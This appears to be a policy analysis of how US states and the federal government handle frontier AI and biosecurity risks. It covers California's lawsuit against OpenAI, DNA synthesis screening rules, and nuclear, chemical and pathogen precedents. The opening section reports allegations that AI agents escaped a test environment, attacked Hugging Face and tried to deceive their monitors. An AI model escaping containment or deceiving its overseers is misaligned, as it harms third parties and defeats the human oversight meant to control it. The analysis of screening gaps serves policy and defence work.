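California has no comparable power to stop a model by sending a letter, so it has gone to court. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which hundreds of its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it to the company. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it monitored these tests. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled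 on the allegations.

The complaint's title page cites two laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance lets the state act against conditions that endanger a community. The title page does not cite SB 53, even though that law covers companies like OpenAI. A breach of SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of almost any other statute as an unlawful business practice.

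The older laws have practical advantages for the state. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties, whereas Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The penalties could be larger too. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and judges have some freedom in deciding what counts as one. If a judge counted each of a million misled customers, the maximum would be

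1,000,000 × $2,500 = $2.5 billion

compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

SB 53 also fits the incident poorly. The attack seems to have injured nobody, so the law would have required OpenAI to report it only if a model had deceived the company in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The state accuses OpenAI's models of trying to deceive their monitors, but it would also have to connect that deception to a catastrophe on the scale the law requires, and OpenAI would dispute the connection.

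Because the suit rests on general laws, a victory for California would do little to settle whether SB 53 is constitutional, but it would show that a state can act against a frontier developer without a law specific to frontier AI. Every state has a consumer protection statute. Federal preemption might not stop such suits, since the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have left general laws in place.

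Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The complaint accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation. It says the company handed over a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

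OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

Even by the state's account, the inquiry produced some information, since OpenAI's answers supplied the figure of more than 80 incidents. A court can also order a company to comply with a subpoena, but this takes time. An investigation into weapons would be harder because a company could argue that its test results would help attackers if they leaked. If the results contained nuclear secrets, the federal government could step in to keep them out of court altogether.

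The state also knew what to ask about, because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and OpenAI had disclosed it. But when a model has learned to help with a biological weapon, there is no victim to complain until someone uses that help. Before then, a warning is most likely to come from the company's own tests, the government's tests or an employee.

California has some leverage over OpenAI that it lacks over other AI companies. WTOP's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) explains that the attorneys general of California and Delaware have unusual powers over OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained a binding agreement that includes security commitments, among them an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney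 general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. The state did not get these commitments through a frontier law, and it could not get them the same way from Google or xAI, which have never been charities.

### Suits by other states and by nonprofits

Florida has no frontier safety law, but it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including negligence, deceptive practices and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General is asking a court to stop the allegedly deceptive practices and hold Altman personally liable. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI, mostly over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to children and vulnerable adults.

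In November, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and two other nonprofits brought the case that comes closest to addressing weapons risk, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies are building something they themselves describe as a catastrophic danger, and it names bioweapons as one of the risks. It cites a filing for investors in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

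Unlike Bonta, these plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about, a requirement that has applied to private parties since 2004. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it had to divert staff and money to respond to a threat. It is doubtful that this covers the risk of a future biological attack, but the nonprofits can also point to the cyberattacks that have already happened.

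If a company's candid warnings become the main evidence against it, its lawyers will want fewer warnings. SB 53 depends on companies being candid about catastrophic risk, but a company can reveal much less without saying anything false.

### Staff, money and the federal side of enforcement

The gap in resources is large but easy to exaggerate. NNSA spends more than $20 billion a year, nearly all of it on work other than testing AI. CAISI's entire budget, which Lori Trahan's office put at $15 million, would pay for fewer than eight trials like Active Site's. A large state could match that budget. It would have more trouble hiring people who understand both frontier models and weapons, because there are few of them and AI companies pay better.

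States have many lawyers who can investigate companies, and they are starting to add technical staff. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes Bonta's plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Eight lawyers besides Bonta appear on the OpenAI complaint. That is a good-sized team for a consumer protection case, but none of these legal or technical jobs requires knowing whether a model's advice about a pathogen would work.

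The table compares what each level can do today.

| Task | Federal government | California |
|---|---|---|
| Test nuclear knowledge | Yes, with cleared specialists | No |
| Test biological knowledge | Yes, including on models without safeguards | Partly, with university specialists and public models |
| See a closed model before release | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |
| Obtain internal records | By agreement or through a specific investigation | Through subpoenas, which companies may resist |
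| Stop people from using a model | Quickly for foreigners, through export controls | Through a court order |
| Punish a broken safety framework | Possibly, as a deceptive practice | Yes, under SB 53 or general law |

Federal prosecutors can charge anyone who uses a model to make a biological or chemical weapon. On November 5, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, with members from the FBI and the department's National Security Division, to coordinate cases involving AI. Its founding memo covers criminal and civil cases, enforcement priorities and guidance on how to judge companies' compliance measures, according to National Law Review. If the task force asks, other parts of the department must notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges, which could slow some cases.

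The task force has also taken over the work of the group the department set up in January to challenge state AI laws. The same officials could therefore be asking California for evidence about a dangerous user while suing the state over its rules for developers.

### Voluntary tests and compulsory lawsuits

Defenders of state enforcement can fairly say that federal expertise is worth little if companies can refuse testing or officials can end it. A developer can decline to sign an agreement with CAISI, and a new administration can change what the office tests, as this one did when it renegotiated the first two agreements. The bills that would make testing compulsory have not passed. In September, the leading companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by their boards. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of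 AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that no court will enforce it.

States, by contrast, have sued. They can also make voluntary promises partly enforceable, because a company that advertises an outside audit and then skips it may have deceived its customers. That would be a fairly ordinary case for an attorney general and wouldn't require classified knowledge.

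Since June, however, Anthropic's voluntary cooperation has been under government pressure. After the export order, the company promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, and it knows that Lutnick can reimpose the controls. Such pressure can work faster than a lawsuit, but it depends on what one administration cares about, which this year has mostly been hacking.

The lawsuits also have a weakness as protection against weapons, because they respond to harm that people already know about. Winning one against OpenAI might force the company to contain its experiments better, which would also reduce some risks from biological research by AI agents. But no one would learn from it whether the next model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen.

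States could make it harder for companies to quietly abandon federal testing. A state could require each large developer to publish whether it had offered CAISI a version of a new model without safeguards, how long the testers had it, and whether they finished before release. Officials could check the answers without access to secrets, and New York's new office might be able to impose such a rule without another statute. The rule could not make CAISI accept the offer or share its findings, but customers and legislators would see when a company had stopped cooperating.

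## Who controls the materials a weapon needs

A chatbot's advice on these weapons cannot hurt anyone unless someone acts on it, and that requires materials. Controls on materials also apply to people who are not covered by any law on AI developers. Congress has divided control between the federal government and the states differently for radioactive, chemical and biological materials. It has not yet decided what to do about synthetic DNA, the material most closely tied to concerns about AI.

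### How a seller checks an order

A customer who wants a piece of DNA sends a company the sequence as text, and the company makes the molecule and mails it. A company that screens orders starts by comparing the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A match proves little by itself, because vaccine researchers need parts of dangerous viruses, and harmless organisms share genes with harmful ones. The company therefore looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

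Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that many companies follow a common screening protocol voluntarily. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the customer. Gammack also warns that comparing orders with known threats becomes less reliable when AI can design unfamiliar sequences.

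Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, has set targets for 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of companies to screen and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to companies that screen, a company picked at random would stop a dangerous order 72 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9). The chance that at least one of three companies would fill the order is then

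1 − 0.72³ ≈ 63 percent

This assumes that the companies don't warn anyone. If they promptly reported every order they refused to the police, the buyer would have to succeed on the first attempt, and the chance of that is 28 percent. Reporting suspicious orders therefore matters a great deal, even when the company has refused them.

### What Washington requires, and of whom

Federal guidance on nucleic acid screening began in 2010 as voluntary advice. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding, and President Trump's May 2025 order for a replacement left the policy uncertain. The government issued the replacement on November 5, 2026.

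Once the new policy is fully in force, in October 2027, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory), only from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, sets out the conditions for certification. Suppliers must check orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm their customers' identities, report flagged orders to the authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that verified software has not authorised, except for limited offline use.

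NIST will test both the software and the suppliers by trying to fool them, whereas the earlier framework relied on suppliers' statements that they complied. A research institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A certified supplier may screen its private customers, but nothing requires it to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. This is a serious gap because someone planning an attack is unlikely to rely on federal funding.

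The gap is due more to the limits of presidential power than to any judgment about who is dangerous. The executive branch can attach conditions to research money, but it needs a statute to impose general duties on private trade. The only federal biosecurity rules with enforceable legal penalties of their own cover a list of named pathogens and toxins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). A separate July policy on high-risk pathogen research also works through funding, but it requires institutions that take federal money to monitor some of their privately funded research, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

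Biosecurity specialists mostly welcomed the screening policy. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of reporting by *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes the policy will lead companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back older ones but does not require them to.

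### What happens when one state requires screening

California had acted five weeks earlier, when Governor Newsom signed AB 1864 on September 30. The law applies to sales regardless of who pays for the DNA. Its final text bars companies from making synthetic DNA or benchtop DNA synthesizers in California, or supplying them to a customer there, unless they follow the 2024 federal framework and publish a statement saying so (GovBuddy, *AB 1864*, 2026). The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each day of a violation.

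Newsom vetoed an earlier screening bill in 2021. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026), he objected to its funding and questioned whether a "patchwork of state and federal regulations" was the best answer to an international problem. The new law avoids the funding objection because it creates no certification office. Without one, California relies on companies' own statements, whereas Washington is about to start testing them.

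The second objection has already proved partly right. AB 1864 adopts the September 2024 version of the federal framework and excludes later versions unless the legislature amends the law. The federal government replaced that framework 36 days after Newsom signed the bill. A company that serves both Californian customers and federal grantees must now follow both the old federal standard and the new one. It can probably satisfy both in most cases, since the new one is generally stricter.

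The old federal framework was due to start requiring companies to recognise sequences by what they do, as well as by what they resemble. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported in October that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this. California delays this requirement until October 2027. Federal officials have little reason to explain a framework they have replaced, so companies may have to work out for themselves what California's law requires.

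The table shows which DNA orders each set of rules covers. S. 3741, a Senate bill, would require screening nationwide. Each seller makes its DNA where it is based. "Private" means without federal research funding.

| Buyer | Seller | California's AB 1864 | New federal policy | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, in California | Texas | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Private, in Nevada | California | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
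| Private, in Nevada | Texas | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Federal grantee in Nevada | Texas | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Private, in Nevada | Abroad | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, but hard to enforce |

In the third row, neither California's current law nor the federal policy requires anyone to check the order. If the seller in Texas doesn't screen voluntarily, the buyer in Nevada can receive the DNA and drive it to Los Angeles. California could prosecute the buyer for preparing an attack, but would probably have no way to know about the purchase. Gammack, who credits California for acting, says a patchwork of state rules would be "easy to route around".

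The California law still does some good. It covers everything made in the state as well as everything sold there, so it applies to more than sales to Californians. Companies that set up screening for Californian customers will probably use it for everyone. But the companies most likely to skip screening also have the most reason to avoid California, and they could still supply an attacker elsewhere.

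AB 1864 is on firmer legal ground than SB 53. It regulates sales to Californians and production in California, much like the pork rule the Supreme Court upheld in 2023, and the Senate committee saw no conflict with the dormant Commerce Clause. The problem for states is mainly practical, because a parcel of DNA can cross a state line as easily as an AI model can.

### The bills that would cover everyone

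S. 3741, the US Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would close most of the gaps in the table. The bill, by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would give the Commerce Department a year to write screening rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to people in the United States. The department would check compliance through audits and unannounced tests. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000, as much as 150 days of violations at California's maximum daily penalty.

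The bill would also create a way to detect an order that a customer has split among several companies. No company can detect this alone, because each sees only the part it sold, so a national or international body needs to combine their records. The bill would protect customers' information, because a drug company does not want its rivals to learn what it is working on.

The bill has no clause on state law. It would replace voluntary federal guidelines, but California's rules would probably stand wherever a company could obey both state and federal law, so the bill would work roughly as a federal floor. Many supporters would prefer uniform rules. In June, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and many scientists signed a letter calling for mandatory screening, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The letter, *In Support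 of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, calls for a consistent national standard rather than conflicting laws.

Preemption is much easier to decide here than for frontier AI. The DNA companies that already screen want binding rules because competitors that don't screen can undercut them. A seller needs only one screening system, so uniform rules would save money without removing much that states value. Congress could reasonably replace AB 1864 with S. 3741, which covers the same sales and checks them better, provided that the federal rules take effect first.

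In July, the House passed a milder bill, H.R. 3029, which would have NIST support voluntary standards. *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, from the House Science Committee, describes this as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". Better standards would help companies that already want to screen but would not affect those that don't. A stronger House bill, H.R. 10197, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee at the end of August. NTI wants the next Congress to merge it with S. 3741 and to cover American companies' sales to foreign customers too.

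### Sellers in other countries

Even a national law would not cover sellers that ship from abroad. About 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends adding the screening of DNA orders to US-China talks on AI. Screening would be a fairly easy subject for those talks, since the cost would fall mostly on DNA companies and neither country would have to slow its AI developers.

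Other governments are also moving toward screening rules, at different speeds. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties for sellers in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025. New Zealand has considered screening rules as part of a reform of its gene technology law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the United States could spread screening without a treaty by requiring it of anyone who sells to Americans. California uses the same method on companies in Texas, but the American market is much larger and the federal government can stop parcels at the border.

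Screening also has technical limits that no law can remove. Monrad and colleagues, who have campaigned for it for years, now think that screening gene-length orders is not enough by itself, and accept that they may one day have to make it a lower priority. They are starting work on other points of control, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

### Radioactive materials: federal rules, state inspectors

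Nuclear law has the most developed division of labour between the federal government and the states. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies use nuclear materials under federal licences, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues. In 1959, Congress allowed states to take over part of this licensing.

A state can take over regulation of most radioactive materials in hospitals, factories and universities if its governor signs an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The state must show that its programme protects the public adequately and is compatible with the federal one. About 40 states have signed agreements, including California in 1962, and these "Agreement States" oversee the great majority of licences. The NRC reviews their work every few years and can take the authority back. It keeps control of reactors, exports and any quantity of material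 large enough to sustain a nuclear chain reaction.

To be compatible, state rules must be nearly identical to the NRC's where differences would cause problems across state lines, as with packaging or licences that other states must recognise. On many other subjects, a state must achieve the federal aim but can be stricter. How closely a state's rules must match therefore depends on how much they affect other states, which is close to the approach economic theory supports.

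The arrangement also gives some protection against a careless regulator at either level. In 2007, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up two fake companies and applied for licences. The NRC granted one within 28 days without visiting the company. An Agreement State planned to inspect the other company's premises first, so the investigators withdrew that application. In a later test, GAO fooled an Agreement State instead. Neither level was reliably better, and a buyer rejected by one regulator could have tried another. The NRC has since tightened its checks and keeps a national register of the most dangerous sources.

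States have much less authority over nuclear power plants. In 1976, California stopped approving new ones until the federal government had found a way to dispose of their waste. Two utilities sued. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal government had sole authority over nuclear safety, apart from the limited powers it had given to states. But the Court unanimously upheld California's law because it accepted that the state's motive was economic. The concern was that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to close early and leave customers to cover the cost.

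The same restriction can therefore be valid or invalid depending on why a state adopted it. If Congress gave a federal agency exclusive authority over the safety of frontier models, California might still be able to limit data centres to protect its electricity customers, but it could not impose the same limit out of fear of biological weapons.

### Chemicals: a floor that disappeared

Congress set a federal minimum for security at chemical plants. A Department of Homeland Security programme, begun in 2007, covered sites that held at least a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals. The department sorted the most dangerous sites into four tiers. Each of these sites had to assess its weaknesses and adopt a security plan that met federal standards, and inspectors checked the result. Owners could choose how to meet the standards, for example with a fence, guards or a different chemical.

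Few states used their freedom to be stricter. The main exception was New Jersey, which has many chemical plants close to large towns and had adopted its own security rules in 2005.

Congress had authorised the programme only for limited periods. In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the authority expired. About 3,200 high-risk sites no longer had to follow their federal security plans, and the government could no longer check their staff against its list of suspected terrorists. More than two years later, Congress still had not revived the programme.

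New Jersey's rules survived because the federal programme had never displaced them. If Congress had barred stricter state rules in 2007, the programme's expiry would presumably have freed New Jersey to act again, but the state would have had to rebuild its rules and find new inspectors. Most states had relied on the federal programme and were left with no security programme when it expired. A federal minimum therefore needs a permanent legal basis or states that are ready to step in, preferably both. The temporary audit duties in last June's Great American AI Act draft could leave a similar gap when they expire.

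### Pathogens: registered laboratories and vetted people

The federal rules on dangerous pathogens began as a response to a mail-order purchase. In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with links to white supremacists, used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria from a supplier in another state. Possessing the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress required controls on transfers the following year and extended them to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001.

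The "select agent" rules now cover roughly 60 pathogens and toxins. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register with the Department of Health and Human Services or the Department of Agriculture, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. The laboratory must also get approval before receiving a sample from another laboratory, report losses and thefts, and admit inspectors. Unlike the new screening policy, these duties apply in every state, regardless of who funds the work.

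States have little formal role, though a state can keep its own register, as North Carolina has done. Federal control makes sense because only about 230 organisations in the country are registered to handle these agents, too few for most states to employ specialists of their own.

The system's weakness is that it depends on a list. A newly designed organism may match nothing on the list, and DNA that encodes only part of a listed virus is often outside the rules. In its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to clarify that the statutes behind the select agent programme, or similar ones, also allow regulation of DNA synthesis. Building on those statutes might be quicker than creating a new system, since the inspectors and penalties already exist.

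### Weapons crimes and the limits of federal law

Criminal laws back up these licensing systems. Federal statutes make it a crime to develop or possess a biological, chemical or radiological weapon, and most also punish attempts and threats. They generally require knowledge or intent, so they would seldom apply to an AI developer that was merely careless about what its model would answer.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court limited the reach of the chemical weapons statute. Carol Anne Bond had put irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle, and the rival got a minor burn on her thumb. The Court overturned Bond's six-year federal sentence. Three of the nine justices would have gone further and held that Congress had no power to punish her conduct under this law.

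The majority left assault with a common irritant to Pennsylvania unless Congress clearly says otherwise. It accepted that terrorism, assassination and acts that could cause mass suffering are different, because states have not traditionally had the main responsibility for them. Serious CBRN attacks therefore fall on the federal side. If the United States ever joined a treaty on AI, Congress could presumably make it binding on the largest developers, but it would need explicit language to reach a person retraining a small model at home.

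### Cambridge acts before Congress

The closest precedent for California's position comes from the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976, Harvard planned a laboratory there for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had just issued safety guidelines, but they bound only researchers with federal funding. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings, and the city suspended the riskier experiments.

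Cambridge then asked eight residents, none of them a molecular biologist, to study the question. After months of testimony, they recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. In February 1977 the city made these rules binding on every laboratory within its limits, including private ones. Other towns and a few states followed. Congress considered more than a dozen bills, including some that would have overridden local rules, but never passed one. Federal rules on recombinant DNA research still apply mainly to institutions that receive federal funding.

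The ordinance did not drive the industry away. Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, though surely more because of its universities than its safety rules. Cambridge's experience also shows that people without specialist training can write workable rules if they borrow a technical standard from an expert body.

AB 1864 follows almost the same pattern, with a smaller government applying to everyone a standard that the federal government wrote for researchers who take its money. But Cambridge was mainly worried about an organism escaping from a laboratory in the city, so its rules covered the source of the danger. California is worried about an attacker who could buy DNA anywhere, and a local rule works much less well against that threat than against a local accident.

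### Which arrangement would suit AI models

The Agreement State programme looks attractive because it combines national standards with local inspectors. Congress could copy it for some businesses connected to AI, with states inspecting DNA companies, automated laboratories and owners of benchtop machines under NIST's standards. State inspectors would be useful because there are many of these businesses and each has to be visited in person.

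Sharing regulation with the states would be less useful for the models themselves than it was for radioactive sources, which thousands of hospitals and factories held. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so 40 state offices would examine the same few products. The NRC's compatibility test would also leave states little freedom, since almost every rule about a model affects other states.

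Exclusive federal control, which Congress chose for reactor safety, suits the parts of AI safety that need secret knowledge. Congress could exclude states from reactor safety partly because the federal government had built the first reactors and already employed the experts. Private companies have most of the AI expertise, so the chemical programme is a better guide for developers' general duties until a federal regulator has proved itself.

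All of these systems rely on physical limits that software lacks. An inspector at a company with radioactive sources can do a simple sum:

expected stock = opening stock + received − shipped − used − decayed

An inventory can show that physical material is missing, but a thief who copies an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so there is no shortage to detect. Many radioactive sources also weaken with time. Cobalt-60, which hospitals use to treat cancer, loses half its activity about every five years, while a copied model stays as capable as it was and becomes cheaper to run as computers improve.

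Pathogens are the weapon material most like AI model weights, because they can also be copied. Someone who steals a trace of bacteria can grow more, and the original vial will look untouched. The select agent rules therefore rely heavily on restricting who has access. Similar rules could protect model weights before release by requiring vetted staff, secure storage and immediate reporting of any theft. They would need to be federal, as the existing programme is, because thieves would look for the least protected copy. They could not control an open-weight model, because its developer has already made the weights public.

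Benchtop synthesisers make the distinction between software and materials less clear, because they turn a file into DNA in the user's own laboratory, with no seller to refuse the order. The new federal policy would require certified machines to block unauthorised jobs, but Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines. No federal rule requires owners of older machines to give them up.
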